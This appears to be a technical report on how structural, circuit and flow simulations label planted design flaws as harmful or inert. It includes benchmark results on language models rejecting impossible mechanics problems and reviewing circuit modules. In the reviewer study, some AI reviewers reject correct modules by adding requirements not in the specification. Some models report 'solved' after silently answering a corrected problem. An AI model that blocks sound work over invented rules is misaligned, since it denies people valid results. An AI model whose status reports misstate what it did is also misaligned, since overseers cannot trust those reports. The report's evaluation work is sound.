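For more complicated shapes, an eigenvalue analysis finds the load factor at which compression cancels the structure's resistance to some sideways movement. Because it assumes a perfect shape, it can overestimate the load the structure can carry. If the load on the unbraced strut were only 20,000 N, the eigenvalue analysis would give a safety factor of 1.38. But if the strut started with a 5 mm bow at its centre, the load would increase the bow, and the largest stress would reach about 322 MPa, well beyond yield. A nonlinear analysis can account for this bending because it applies the load in steps and updates the strut's shape as it bends.

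Limit analysis finds the load at which a ductile structure has yielded in enough places to collapse. If the middle support of a two-span beam sinks, the beam bends before anyone loads it, which changes the load at which it first yields. In standard theory, the collapse load stays the same, because the initial bending no longer matters by the time the beam collapses. A planted error in the support's height could therefore be labeled harmful under the yield criterion but inert under the collapse criterion.

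A beam can survive one heavy load but deform a little more each time the load returns, until it is useless. If the load stays below the beam's *shakedown* limit, the deformation stops increasing after some number of cycles. This limit can be lower than the load that would make the beam collapse in a single application.

Fatigue is the most likely cause of a wrong label in machines, because cracks can grow under stresses far below yield. Suppose a shaft has a fillet where its diameter changes, and the local stress there swings between −60 and +60 MPa. The planted flaw removes the fillet, so the stress swings between −120 and +120 MPa instead. The steel yields at 250 MPa, so both designs pass a static check. The collapse load also barely changes, because the narrowest cross-section is the same and ductile steel can yield slightly at the corner and transfer load to the surrounding metal.

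A stress-life analysis gives a different result because, for many metals, the number of cycles to failure is roughly proportional to the stress raised to a negative power. If the power is −5, a flaw that doubles the stress divides the life by 2⁵, or 32. A shaft that would have lasted 3.2 million cycles then lasts 100,000. If the design requires a million cycles, the margin falls from +2.2 million to −900,000, and the flaw is harmful.

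The exponent must be measured in tests on the material, and its value can change the label. With an exponent of −3, the life would fall only eightfold, to 400,000 cycles. A shaft required to last 300,000 cycles would then pass, although it would fail with an exponent of −5.

Once a crack exists, peak stress is no longer a useful measure. Engineers instead calculate a *stress intensity factor*, K, which combines the stress in the surrounding material, σ, with the length of the crack, a. For a crack running inward from the edge of a wide plate, K = 1.12 σ√(πa), and the plate breaks when K reaches the material's fracture toughness. At a stress of 100 MPa and a toughness of 30 MPa√m, the critical length is about 23 mm.

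A planted crack can be far shallower than this depth and still shorten a structure's life. Crack growth per cycle is often roughly proportional to the cube of the change in K. On that assumption, if the stress cycles between zero and 100 MPa, a plate that starts with a 4 mm crack lasts only 37% as long as one that starts with a 1 mm crack, although both would pass a check for immediate fracture.

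An analysis can also be accurate for one quantity and inaccurate for another. Yang and Wang analysed a clamped, curved strip that snaps through when pushed in the middle. In one example, a simplified textbook method gave the snapping force to within 0.3%, but its value for the bending moment at the clamps was off by 68%. An evaluator could safely use that method if failure meant snapping, but not if it meant yielding at the clamps.

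### Sharp inner corners

The doubled stress in the shaft assumes that the corner still has a small radius, as real machined corners do. If the analyst models the corner as perfectly sharp, linear elastic theory gives an infinite stress there. *Numerical solution for the stress near a hole with corners* (2020) shows that this happens when the material fills an angle of more than 180° around the corner, as in the inside corner of an L-shaped bracket. The stress stays finite when the angle is less than 180°.

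Near such a corner, displacement varies as r^λ, where r is the distance from the corner and λ is less than 1. Stress depends on how quickly displacement changes with distance, so it varies as r^(λ−1), which grows without limit as r approaches zero. λ depends on the corner's angle and supports. *Normal-normal continuous symmetric stresses in mixed finite element elasticity* (2025) uses an L-shaped test problem with a 270° corner and fixed edges, for which λ is about 0.595. With free edges, which are more common at the inside corner of a machine part, λ is about 0.544, so stress varies as r^(−0.456).

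A finite-element program cannot return an infinite stress, because it samples the stress a short distance from the corner. Halving the element size halves that distance and multiplies the computed peak stress by about 2^0.456, or 1.37. If 4 mm elements give 150 MPa, refinement gives the following results.

| Element size at the corner | Computed peak stress | Verdict if the steel yields at 250 MPa |
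|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 150 MPa | Passes |
| 2 mm | 206 MPa | Passes |
| 1 mm | 282 MPa | Fails |
| 0.5 mm | 387 MPa | Fails |

The load and the design are the same in every row, so whether this corner passes a peak-stress criterion depends on the mesh. Running the clean twin on an equally fine mesh doesn't solve the problem. If the clean twin has a fillet, its stress settles at a finite value as the mesh gets finer, while the stress in the flawed design keeps rising. With enough refinement, the missing fillet would count as harmful under any load, however small.

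These corners are also difficult for more advanced methods. *A Singularity Guided Nyström Method for Elastostatics on Two Dimensional Domains* (2025) tests a method that divides only the boundary of a part and automatically uses smaller divisions near corners. The error still grew as the corner changed from outward to inward, and the inward corner needed many more divisions.

The simplest way to get a stable verdict is to model the small radius that the real part would have and refine the mesh until the stress there stops changing. If the material is ductile and the load is steady, the analyst can instead use the collapse load, which depends on forces across whole sections and stays finite.

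An analyst can also measure how strong the singularity is. *Efficient recovery-based error estimation for the smoothed finite element method* (2012) describes a generalised stress intensity factor, a finite number that depends on the loading and sets the scale of the stress field around the corner. The analyst can compare this factor with a critical value from tests on similar corners. *Enhanced error estimator based on a nearly equilibrated moving least squares recovery* (2012) explains that a crack is the limiting case because the material fills the full 360° around the tip.

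### Thirty impossible problems

Yang and Wang studied 30 pairs of mechanics problems, six from each of five families. They used solvers to certify planted flaws and then tested whether language models would reject them.

| Problem | Planted impossibility | Check by OpenSees |
|---|---|---|
| Two-span beam with a sunken support | The load exceeds the collapse load | The beam collapses before the stated load |
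| Beam on a bed that pushes but cannot pull | A gauge shows downward movement at an end that must lift | The end lifts |
| Clamped, curved strip | The strip is supposed to snap through but is too shallow | The force rises steadily and the strip never snaps |
| Spinning turbine disk | The test speed exceeds the burst speed | None |
| Disk shrink-fitted onto a shaft | The fit is supposedly tight after a test that loosens it | None |

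The two methods that had to agree to one part in a million calculated the answer differently. For the beam's shakedown limit, for example, one started from the ways the beam could deform and the other from the internal moments it could sustain. Yang and Wang also rejected problems within 5% of the point where the type of answer would change, and problems whose result would change noticeably if the wording were read differently.

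Yang and Wang then repeated three of the families in OpenSees, an earthquake-engineering simulator. All 62 checks passed. Some compared numbers, and others tested behaviour, such as whether the planted flaw appeared. The numbers had to match the answer key within 0.1% to 0.2% for the two beam families and 3% for the strip. The strip needed a wider tolerance because the answer key used a simplified description of its movement and OpenSees did not. Yang and Wang gave the OpenSees strip a slight asymmetry, equal to a thousandth of its height, so that it could buckle to one side.

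This is strong evidence that the answers follow from the equations, and it supports calling the stated conditions impossible under the stated theory. It does not show that the theory is accurate for real beams and disks. The two main methods solve the same governing model, so they would share any mistake in it. For example, the beam model allows plastic hinges only at a few chosen sections. If a real beam's flange buckled locally at a lower load, the two methods would still agree to one part in a million, but both would overestimate the beam's strength.

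Yang and Wang gave the problems to 14 models, which had no tools and were not warned that a problem might be flawed. The models had to label each problem "solved" or "cannot solve". The table gives the first set of results, including a separate test of 25 sound problems.

| Model | Sound problems solved (of 25) | Flawed versions rejected (of 30) | Sound versions rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
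| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

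Models that solved more problems were not always better at rejecting impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems than Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many flawed versions. The ten rejections by gpt-oss-120b were weak evidence that it had detected flaws, because it rejected even more of the sound problems, and each time it cited the difficulty of calculating by hand.

A rejection count can also miss flaws that a model did find. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 flawed versions between them, yet all 12 replies mentioned the flaw. In 11 of these, the model answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". An engineer who read the replies would have seen the warnings, but software that read only the status would have recorded 12 missed flaws. (AI raters classified these replies, and no human expert checked their classifications, although separate numerical checks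 supported the finding about corrected problems.)

The scores were also unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed versions in its first three runs, but only 12 in a later run with the same prompt. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or its replies varied that much. When they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30 flawed versions. Opus 4.8's rejections also rose from 9 to 30, but it solved five fewer of the sound versions and wrongly rejected two. Solvers can establish whether a flaw is real, but a reviewer's measured detection rate still depends on the prompt.

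### Parts that people broke on purpose

Two teams have planted flaws in 3D-printed parts and tested them to failure, which allows a limited comparison with simulation. In *Cyber-Physical Vunerabilities in Additive Manufacturing Systems*, Sturm, Williams and colleagues printed nylon tensile specimens, the narrow-waisted bars that laboratories pull apart to measure strength, and put a void inside some of them. In a finite-element analysis, the von Mises stress was highest at the void. Every specimen with a void broke there, while the others broke normally. The voids reduced the average yield load by 14%, from 1,085 N to 930 N, and the strain at failure from 10.4% to 5.8%.

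The simulation therefore identified where the specimens would break. Sturm and colleagues did not report a simulated failure load, so it is unknown whether the simulation would have predicted the 14% reduction. A linear analysis with a peak-stress criterion would probably have overestimated the reduction. Even a round void roughly doubles the local elastic stress, which would put first yield at about half the original load. A void with sharp edges has the same problem as a sharp corner. An analysis that let the nylon yield and redistribute the load would probably have come closer to 14%.

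As with the bracket, whether the void is labeled harmful or inert would depend on the requirement. At a load of 1,000 N, the specimen yields with the void but not without it, so the void is harmful. At 800 N, the specimen doesn't yield even with the void, so the void is inert. The void is also harmful if the part has to stretch by 8% before breaking, but predicting that would require a model of how printed nylon tears.

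In *dr0wned* (2016), Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues sabotaged the design of a plastic propeller for a small drone. In the laboratory, a propeller printed from the original design ran at more than 15,000 revolutions per minute for over five minutes. One printed from an altered design broke after about ten seconds, at 10,457 revolutions per minute. The forces on a propeller rise roughly with the square of its speed, so the original withstood at least twice the load that broke the altered one.

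In a flight test, the drone flew normally for more than five minutes with four propellers of the original design. The team then replaced one with a sabotaged propeller. It survived several rapid climbs but broke during another, after 1 minute 43 seconds. The drone fell and was badly damaged. These results meet the but-for test, though they come from very few propellers.

The team also found an inert flaw when they drilled holes in a normal propeller before altering the design file. The propeller could still run at the motor's top speed without breaking. They suggest that round cavities may spread stress, whereas cracks and sharp corners concentrate it. But a round hole still raises the elastic stress at its edge, so a simulation with a strict first-yield criterion might have classified the holes as harmful.

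Belikovetsky and colleagues found their flaw by trial and error and didn't publish a stress analysis of it. Simulating the altered shape alone might not have predicted the break, because the change also affected the pattern in which the printer laid down plastic, which weakened the part further. A standard analysis assumes a material has the same properties in every direction, which is often wrong for printed plastic. Researchers at New York University also found that a part's orientation during printing could affect the result, according to Campus Technology's *NYU Researchers Find Cybersecurity Risks in 3D Printing* (2016).

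The flight test also needs a different analysis from the laboratory break. A static calculation might explain why a propeller broke within seconds as its speed rose, but the propeller in the flight test survived several climbs before it broke. A later version of *dr0wned* (Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2017) describes the attack as a reduction in fatigue life. Such a reduction can in principle be predicted, since a thesis by Ketcham (2010) reports that a fairly simple stress calculation can give reasonable estimates of fatigue life for a model-scale propeller. For the drone, the prediction would have required fatigue data for plastic printed in the altered pattern, and the only way to get those data is to print specimens and break them.

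## How does circuit simulation decide whether a circuit fails?

A flaw in a circuit can produce a wrong voltage, a late signal or a wrong logical value. Engineers simulate each of these failures differently, and a flaw that causes failure in one simulation may have no effect in another.

### Voltages, delays and logic

The most detailed method in common use is SPICE, a program from the 1970s whose descendants still simulate circuits transistor by transistor. The user supplies a netlist, which lists every component and its connections, and the program calculates the voltage at each node (connection point). The equations come from Kirchhoff's two laws. The currents flowing into a node must equal the currents flowing out, and the voltage changes around any closed loop must add up to zero. A model of each component relates the component's current to its voltage. This relation is a straight line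 for a resistor but a steep curve for a diode or transistor, so the program cannot solve the equations in one step.

The simulator uses Newton's method to find the circuit's voltages. It starts from a guess, replaces each nonlinear component's current-voltage curve with its tangent at that point, solves the resulting linear equations and uses the answer as its next guess. Suppose a 5 V supply drives a diode through a 1,000 Ω resistor. The diode's current is 10⁻¹⁴ × (e^(V/0.025) − 1) amperes, where V is the voltage across it, and the resistor's current is (5 − V)/1,000. Kirchhoff's current law requires the two to be equal. From a first guess of 0.700 V, the method gives 0.682 V, 0.673 V and then 0.670 V, where it settles to three decimal places. The current is 4.33 mA. If the diode can carry at most 5 mA, the margin is 0.67 mA. A planted flaw that replaced the resistor with one of 820 Ω would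 raise the current to 5.27 mA and make the margin negative.

A capacitor's current depends on how quickly its voltage changes, so the simulation has to follow the circuit over time. In *Identifying Undetectable Defects Using Equivalence Checking*, Hedrich, Abel and colleagues write the equations for a whole circuit as f(x, ẋ, u) = 0, where x lists the unknown voltages and currents, ẋ their rates of change and u the inputs. SPICE divides time into short steps, replaces each rate of change with the change over one step, and applies Newton's method at every step. Steps that are too long can change whether a circuit passes. For example, a capacitor that charges towards 1 V with a time constant of 1 ns (a billionth of a second) reaches 0.5 V after 0.693 ns. The simplest stepping rule gives 0.728 ns with steps of 0.1 ns and 0.875 ns with steps of 0.5 ns. If the circuit had to reach 0.5 V within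 0.80 ns, it would pass with the shorter steps but wrongly fail with the longer ones.

SPICE is too slow for a digital chip with millions of transistors, so digital designers usually simulate logic gates instead. Each gate's output is 0 or 1 and changes a set time after its inputs do. These delays come from the manufacturer's data and the lengths of the wires. This method can show that a signal arrives too late, but not that an amplifier's output is 50 mV too low.

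The fastest option is to simulate the source code, which describes what the circuit should store after each clock tick. This simulation normally treats the logic between ticks as taking no time, so it can reveal a wrong calculation but not a late one. Its results can also differ from the finished circuit's behavior, as they did for the AES-T800 Trojan. Some researchers also leave out delays when they simulate gates, as Xiao and colleagues did to estimate how often each gate in their Trust-Hub designs switches. They excluded manufacturers' timing from their experiment.

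### Slow chips and mismatched transistors

Manufacturing makes transistors faster in some chips than in others of the same design, and supply voltage and temperature vary in use. Designers simulate the circuit at selected extremes of manufacturing process, voltage and temperature, called corners. A slow corner might combine slow transistors with a low supply voltage and an unfavourable temperature. For labelling a flaw, each corner is another load case.

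Suppose a clock ticks every 1.0 ns, and a signal must pass through a chain of gates before the next tick. In the version without the flaw, the typical delay through the chain is 0.80 ns. The planted flaw adds an unnecessary gate, which raises the typical delay to 0.90 ns. The slow corner multiplies every delay by 1.15.

| Design | Typical delay | Typical margin | Slow-corner delay | Slow-corner margin |
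|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 0.80 ns | 0.20 ns | 0.92 ns | 0.08 ns |
| Flawed design | 0.90 ns | 0.10 ns | 1.035 ns | −0.035 ns |

The flaw counts as harmful because only the flawed design fails at the slow corner. Any path with a typical delay above 0.87 ns fails at this corner. An evaluator who simulated only typical chips, or simulated the source code without delays, would conclude that the flaw was harmless.

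Engineers usually find slow paths with static timing analysis rather than by simulating signals. It adds up the delays along every path and reports the time left over, known as slack. *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptographic design with a 300 MHz clock, which ticks every 3.33 ns, and a slack of 0.151 ns. A flaw that slowed its slowest path by about 5% would use up that slack. But timing analysis doesn't test what the circuit calculates. In the same project, every build met its timing requirements even though a table of constants contained only zeros. The team found the mistake about three and a half weeks later, when two of the six operations gave wrong results on the board.

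Corners usually shift all the transistors on a chip together. But neighbouring transistors with identical drawings also differ slightly, and some circuits depend on closely matched pairs. Designers study this mismatch with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each transistor random variations, simulate the circuit, and repeat this many times to find the share of chips that would fail. According to *Testing A/MS Circuits More Intelligently* (Sunter, 2026), designers use these runs to make sure that a circuit works across 3 to 8 standard deviations of process variation.

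A textbook example is an amplifier with a matched pair of input transistors and a permitted error of 5 mV. Suppose the error caused by mismatch has a standard deviation of 1.5 mV in the clean design. The planted flaw shrinks both transistors to a quarter of their area. Mismatch is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the area, so the standard deviation doubles to 3 mV. A simulation of the typical circuit shows no error in either design because it treats the two transistors as identical. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.09% of the clean amplifiers and 9.6% of the flawed ones would exceed 5 mV in Monte Carlo runs.

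Both designs therefore fail sometimes, so the but-for test needs a limit on the share of failing chips. If the limit is 1%, the clean twin passes and the flaw counts as harmful, but at 0.05% the clean twin fails too and the pair is undecided. Checking a limit that strict also takes many thousands of runs.

### What counts as a detected defect

Chip manufacturers evaluate their production tests by simulating a circuit with one defect at a time, such as a short between two wires, to find out whether the tests would catch it. For digital circuits, according to MCADCafe's *Fault Simulation*, a test detects a fault if the faulty circuit's outputs differ from the good circuit's when the tester samples them.

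Analogue circuits need a different rule because a range of outputs can be acceptable. Sunter (2017), in *Analog Fault Simulation Challenges and Solutions*, compares each measured performance with its test limits, and any digital outputs with those of the defect-free circuit. If a performance falls outside its limits or a digital output differs, the test has detected the defect. Sunter also warns that some faults are detectable only at a process corner or under an extreme test condition.

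In January 2026, the engineering association IEEE published a standard for this kind of accounting, IEEE 2427-2025, known in draft as P2427. It defines how to list the possible defects, determine which ones a set of tests detects, and report the result (IEEE, 2026). Sunter, a former chair of the working group, explains that the standard requires results only for shorts and opens (broken connections), and only for a typical process. A report could therefore meet the minimum requirement without covering an 820 Ω resistor in place of a 1,000 Ω one, or a path that is too slow only at the slow corner. The standard also leaves failures from combinations of ordinary variations to Monte Carlo simulation.

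A defect may change an output enough for a tester to notice while the product still works. A circuit may also compensate for a defect. Mayukh Bhattacharya of the design-software company Synopsys, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Standardizing Defect Coverage In Analog/Mixed Signal Test*, gives the example of a phase-locked loop, a circuit that uses feedback to keep two signals in step. It may still work with a defect inside it, so a chip can have low defect coverage and perform well in the field. In the terms used for planted flaws, such a defect is inert. The standard includes a second measure, detectable defect coverage, which excludes undetectable defects from the total, just as a mutation score can exclude equivalent mutants.

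Whether a simulated circuit fails can depend as much on the tolerance, meaning how much change in its output is acceptable, as on the circuit itself. In *Fault Effect Propagation using Verilog-A for Analog Test Coverage*, Prabhakaran, Sokar and Mejri put 375 faults, one at a time, into a circuit that supplies a reference voltage. They measured the average current at the far end of a chain of circuits that depend on it, and counted a fault as detected if the current changed by more than 10%. This rule detected 36% of the faults. Another 51% changed the current by less than 10%, and 13% did not change it, so counting any change would have raised the detected share to 87%. The detected share is the share of harmful faults only if the tolerance matches what the product's specification allows.

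Evaluators who want limits set before a flaw was planted could start with the IEEE P2427 Working Group's *Analogue Benchmark Circuits*, a free collection that includes transistor-level netlists, models of typical chips and process corners, and specifications. Some of the circuits also have lists of possible defects.

### Inputs that nobody tried

A simulation covers only the inputs it is given. Hedrich and colleagues studied 438 possible defects in a voltage reference circuit, and the standard test signal revealed 196 of them. They then used an equivalence checker, a program that compares the good and defective circuits, to look for states where the outputs differ most and to construct signals that reach them. These signals revealed another 54 defects. The method classified 88 defects as undetectable and left 100 as "unprovable", either because the comparison did not finish or because a suspected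 difference did not appear in simulation.

These groups only roughly match the labels harmful, inert and undecided. Hedrich and colleagues measured the size and duration of the difference in output and compared the result with what a tester could notice. They did not check whether the defective circuit violated its specification. They also tested only a sample of the possible voltages, so an "undetectable" verdict depends on the sampling and the chosen threshold.

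In principle, simulation can check a digital circuit completely, but there are often too many cases to simulate, as with the 128-bit input of AES-T800, and random tests can easily miss a rare one. Suppose a circuit compares two 32-bit numbers, and a planted flaw makes it give the wrong answer for one particular pair. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of finding the flaw.

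Formal checking treats the inputs as unknowns. An engineer states a property that must always hold, such as "the output is 1 exactly when the two numbers are equal". A program, often built around a SAT solver, then searches for inputs that violate the property. If it finds any, they demonstrate the flaw. If it proves that none exist, the property holds for every input.

Most circuits also have memory, so their behaviour depends on earlier inputs. A *bounded* check covers every sequence of inputs up to a chosen number of clock ticks, but it can miss a violation that takes longer to appear. An unbounded proof covers sequences of any length. A program can construct one by induction, proving that the property holds after reset and that if it holds at one tick, it also holds at the next.

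Park and colleagues used both kinds of check on a card that stores secret cryptographic keys. In the first version of the design, two units shared a hashing circuit, and nothing prevented them from using it at the same time. This could let a hostile host computer recover a protected key, even though every output was correct. The team used a formal tool to check whether two units could ever use the hashing circuit at once. A bounded check found that this could happen in the third clock cycle after reset.

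To keep the problem manageable, the team had left out the details of the memories and calculation units and let their outputs take any value. This simplification can add behaviour that the real circuit never shows, but it can't remove any. A proof therefore also applies to the real circuit, but a violation might be impossible there. The team confirmed the violation it had found by simulating the design without the simplification. For the corrected version, two tools proved that the hashing circuit could never have two users, however long it ran. As expected, the proof failed when the team removed one of the safeguards.

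The proof covers only the property the team wrote down, so it does not rule out the card leaking a secret by some other route.

### How many changes a set of tests missed

AI agents directed by one operator had written most of this design and its tests. The finished card gave correct results in all 85 of the 285 official test cases that its interface could handle, and on 484 other known answers. The tests for its supporting software had caught all 402 flaws that the agents had written to challenge them, but only because the agents had to rework the tests until they caught every flaw.

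For a fairer measure, Park and colleagues used a tool that changed one random bit in the netlist of a hardware module. They made 399 such changes across three modules and ran the existing simulation tests, which caught 303 of them (76%). The tests caught 92% of the changes in one module, 67% in the second and 53% in the third. The team then examined the 96 changes that the tests missed.

| Result | Changes |
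|---|---|
| Caught by the simulation tests | 303 |
| Missed, and proved equivalent to the original | 19 |
| Missed, and proved different from the original | 22 |
| Missed, and undecided | 55 |

The tests caught 93% of the non-equivalent changes if all 55 undecided ones are equivalent, and 80% if none are. An evaluator who used these tests as the oracle and counted any change in behaviour as a failure would have wrongly labelled between 22 and 77 of the 399 changes as inert.

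The missed changes showed where the tests were weak. The module with the 53% rate recovers a shared key from an encrypted message. If the message is invalid, the module must return a random-looking value, but none of its measured tests included an invalid message. An agent wrote new tests based on the specification, and on a fresh set of 50 random changes, these raised the module's rate from 48% to 74%. The original design passed all the new tests, so the gap had been in the earlier tests. These rates should not be applied directly to sabotage, because changing a single bit does not imitate a missing safeguard, such as the one that should have kept two units from sharing the hashing circuit.

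### Selecting and scoring flaws with the same check

Park and colleagues also tested AI reviewers on planted flaws. A script made random one-line edits to security-critical code, such as deleting a term or reversing a comparison. It kept an edit only if the design still passed its functional checks but failed a security check. The team used eight flaws, four affecting key custody (the protection of stored keys) and four affecting the circuit that must reject malformed signatures.

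An AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, looked for each flaw in five sessions, with a prompt that named the part of the design to examine. It found the signature flaws in all 20 sessions but the custody flaws in only 3 of 20. Formal checks flagged all four custody flaws.

The experiment's design guaranteed formal checking a perfect score. For custody flaws, the security check that decided which edits to keep was the formal check itself, so a flaw that it missed could not enter the set. The functional checks were bound to score zero for the same reason. The team also wrote one of the formal checks, which covered two of the four flaws, specifically for this experiment. The result does show that the reviewers missed flaws that a formal check can find, but it doesn't measure how many custody flaws formal checks would miss. The evidence of harm is somewhat stronger, because three of the four flaws also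 failed security checks in simulation.

Suppose 100 edits break a security rule and check A recognises 70 of them. If the organisers keep only those 70, A scores 100% and its 30 misses are hidden. Suppose a second team then writes check B without seeing A, and B recognises 60 of the original 100, including 45 that A also found. A scores 45 out of 60, or 75%, on the edits B found, and B scores 45 out of 70, or 64%, on the edits A found. If the two checks miss edits independently, the organisers can estimate the total number of harmful edits as 70 × 60/45, or about 93, without knowing that the true number is 100. If both checks tend to miss the same subtle edits, this estimate will be too low and both scores too high.

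A simulator can still supply the labels for a test of human or AI reviewers. But the organisers shouldn't then enter the same simulator in the test and report that it outperformed the reviewers.

### Reviewers who reject sound circuits

A reviewer who rejects every design will catch every flaw, so an evaluation also needs correct versions of the same designs, reliably labelled. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) collected 114 pairs of circuit modules, each pair consisting of a correct version and a faulty version with the same specification. Most of the faults were real mistakes by AI code generators, and engineers planted the other 17. Reviewers saw one version at a time and judged it without running a simulation.

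| Reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (extended thinking) | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |
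| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |

Together, the reviewers rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. GPT-4.1 missed fewer faults than either version of Claude Haiku 5.5, but rejected more than half of the correct modules. False rejections often came from misapplying the rules of the design language or adding requirements that were not in the specification. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped some of the weaker reviewers and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%.

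Mahmud used simulation to label the modules. He ran each one through its existing testbench, a program that supplies inputs and checks the outputs, and kept the 120 pairs in which the correct version passed and the faulty one failed. He then inspected the faulty modules that had failed by only a few mismatches and found that six were functionally equivalent to the correct versions. Three of the six contained explicit delay instructions that made their outputs change too late for the testbench. Synthesis tools normally ignore such instructions, so the finished hardware would have worked. The other three failed because of how the simulator or the reference design handled the moment before the first clock tick.

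Mahmud removed these six pairs, whose faults were inert. They had accounted for 59 of the reviewers' 118 apparent misses in the original set.

Testbenches can also enforce rules that the specification never mentions. *RTL-BenchMT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found such cases in benchmarks that ask AI models to write circuits. Some testbenches required a register to start at 0 although the description gave no starting value. Some descriptions did not specify whether a reset should take effect immediately or wait for the next clock tick, so a reasonable design could fail. The affected benchmarks included VerilogEval, the source of 97 of Mahmud's 114 tasks. He had excluded tasks with incomplete or contradictory specifications, but he did not use formal checking to confirm the remaining labels, so a module labelled "correct" could still fail on an input that its testbench never tried. Labelling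 errors are unlikely to explain most of the 325 rejections, because the best reviewers accepted 98% of the same modules.

Real faults were harder to find than artificial ones. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a version with a single artificial change, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Park and colleagues' custody flaws were also small artificial edits, yet reviewers missed them in 17 of 20 sessions. One possible reason for the difference is that Mahmud's modules were at most 134 lines long and came with a full specification, whereas Park's reviewers had to recognise a breach of a security rule stated in a comment 13 to 59 lines away. Neither study tested this explanation.

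## How do flow and process simulators decide whether equipment fails?

Some planted flaws affect equipment that carries a fluid, changes its composition or moves through it, such as a pipe, a chemical reactor or a wing. Engineers use two kinds of simulator for such equipment. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) calculates the fluid's velocity, pressure and temperature at up to hundreds of millions of points in or around one piece of equipment. A process simulator describes each vessel with a few equations but covers a whole plant, so it can calculate how a change in one vessel affects the others.

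### A narrow pipe, by hand

A straight pipe needs neither simulator. The pressure lost to friction is

Δp = f × (L/D) × ρv²/2,

where f is a friction factor that engineers look up, L the pipe's length, D its inside diameter, ρ the fluid's density and v its average speed. If the flow in litres per second stays the same, v is proportional to 1/D² and v² to 1/D⁴. The formula contains another 1/D, so the pressure loss varies as D⁻⁵. A pipe that is 10% too narrow therefore needs 1/0.9⁵, or 1.69, times the pressure, which is 69% more.

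Suppose a pump sends 4 litres of water a second through a pipe 20 m long and 50 mm wide, with a friction factor of 0.02. The water moves at 2.04 m/s and loses 16.6 kilopascals (kPa) of pressure. If the pump can supply 25 kPa, the margin is 8.4 kPa. A planted flaw that narrows the pipe to 45 mm raises the loss to 28.1 kPa and reduces the margin to −3.1 kPa.

Water would still flow, but the rate would fall until the friction loss matched the pump's 25 kPa. That happens at about 3.77 litres a second, only 6% below the intended flow. If the water cools a machine and normally warms by 30°C, it would now warm by about 32°C. The flawed design would therefore fail a requirement for 4 litres a second but might easily pass a temperature limit.

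The 69% also depends on a constant friction factor. In a very smooth pipe, the friction factor falls slightly as the pipe narrows, so the pressure loss rises by about 65%. In flow too slow for turbulence, the pressure loss varies as D⁻⁴ and rises by 52%.

### Averaging the turbulence

For more complicated shapes, CFD divides the space around or inside the equipment into small cells and solves the Navier–Stokes equations in each. For a fluid of constant density, these are

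ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure and μ the viscosity. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with density times acceleration on the left and the forces from pressure and viscosity on the right. The second means that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it. A third equation, for energy, gives the temperature.

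Turbulence makes flow hard to simulate. Air flowing over a wing contains eddies of every size from metres down to fractions of a millimetre, and no computer can track them all for a whole aircraft. Most engineers therefore solve for the average flow, using the *Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes* (RANS) equations. But averaging loses information. If the speed at some point alternates between 8 and 12 m/s, its average is 10 and the square of that average is 100, while the average of the squares is 104. The forces depend on the squares, and the averaged equations provide no way to calculate the missing 4. A turbulence model has to estimate it, usually by treating the eddies as extra viscosity. Several turbulence models are in common use, and they give different answers.

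*Large-eddy simulation* (LES) calculates the large eddies as they move and models only those smaller than a cell. Eddies close to a surface are so small that even LES takes too much computation for an aircraft, so *wall-modelled* LES replaces the thin layer next to the surface with a formula. Hybrid methods use RANS near the surface and LES further away. All of these methods take much more computation than RANS, which remains the usual method for wings with their flaps extended, according to *Fourth AIAA High-Lift Prediction Workshop*.

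The choice matters most when the flow *separates*, meaning it stops following the surface and leaves a region of slow, swirling fluid behind. A wing stalls when separation spreads so far that tilting the wing further reduces its lift. Separation also increases the pressure loss in a sharply widening duct, and can cause a hot spot where coolant no longer sweeps past a surface.

A simulation that averages over time can miss a flaw that causes vibration. Suppose a rod 20 mm thick sticks out into water flowing at 5 m/s. Eddies break away from its two sides alternately, at a frequency of about 0.2 times the speed divided by the thickness, or 50 Hz. If the rod's natural frequency is 80 Hz, it barely responds. A planted flaw makes the rod 25% longer. Natural frequency is inversely proportional to length squared, so it drops to 51 Hz, close enough to the eddy frequency for the rod to resonate. A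 steady RANS simulation, which averages over time, would show a slightly larger average force on the longer rod but no vibration. The analyst needs a simulation that follows the flow over time and a failure criterion based on the rod's movement or fatigue life.

### How far the codes disagree

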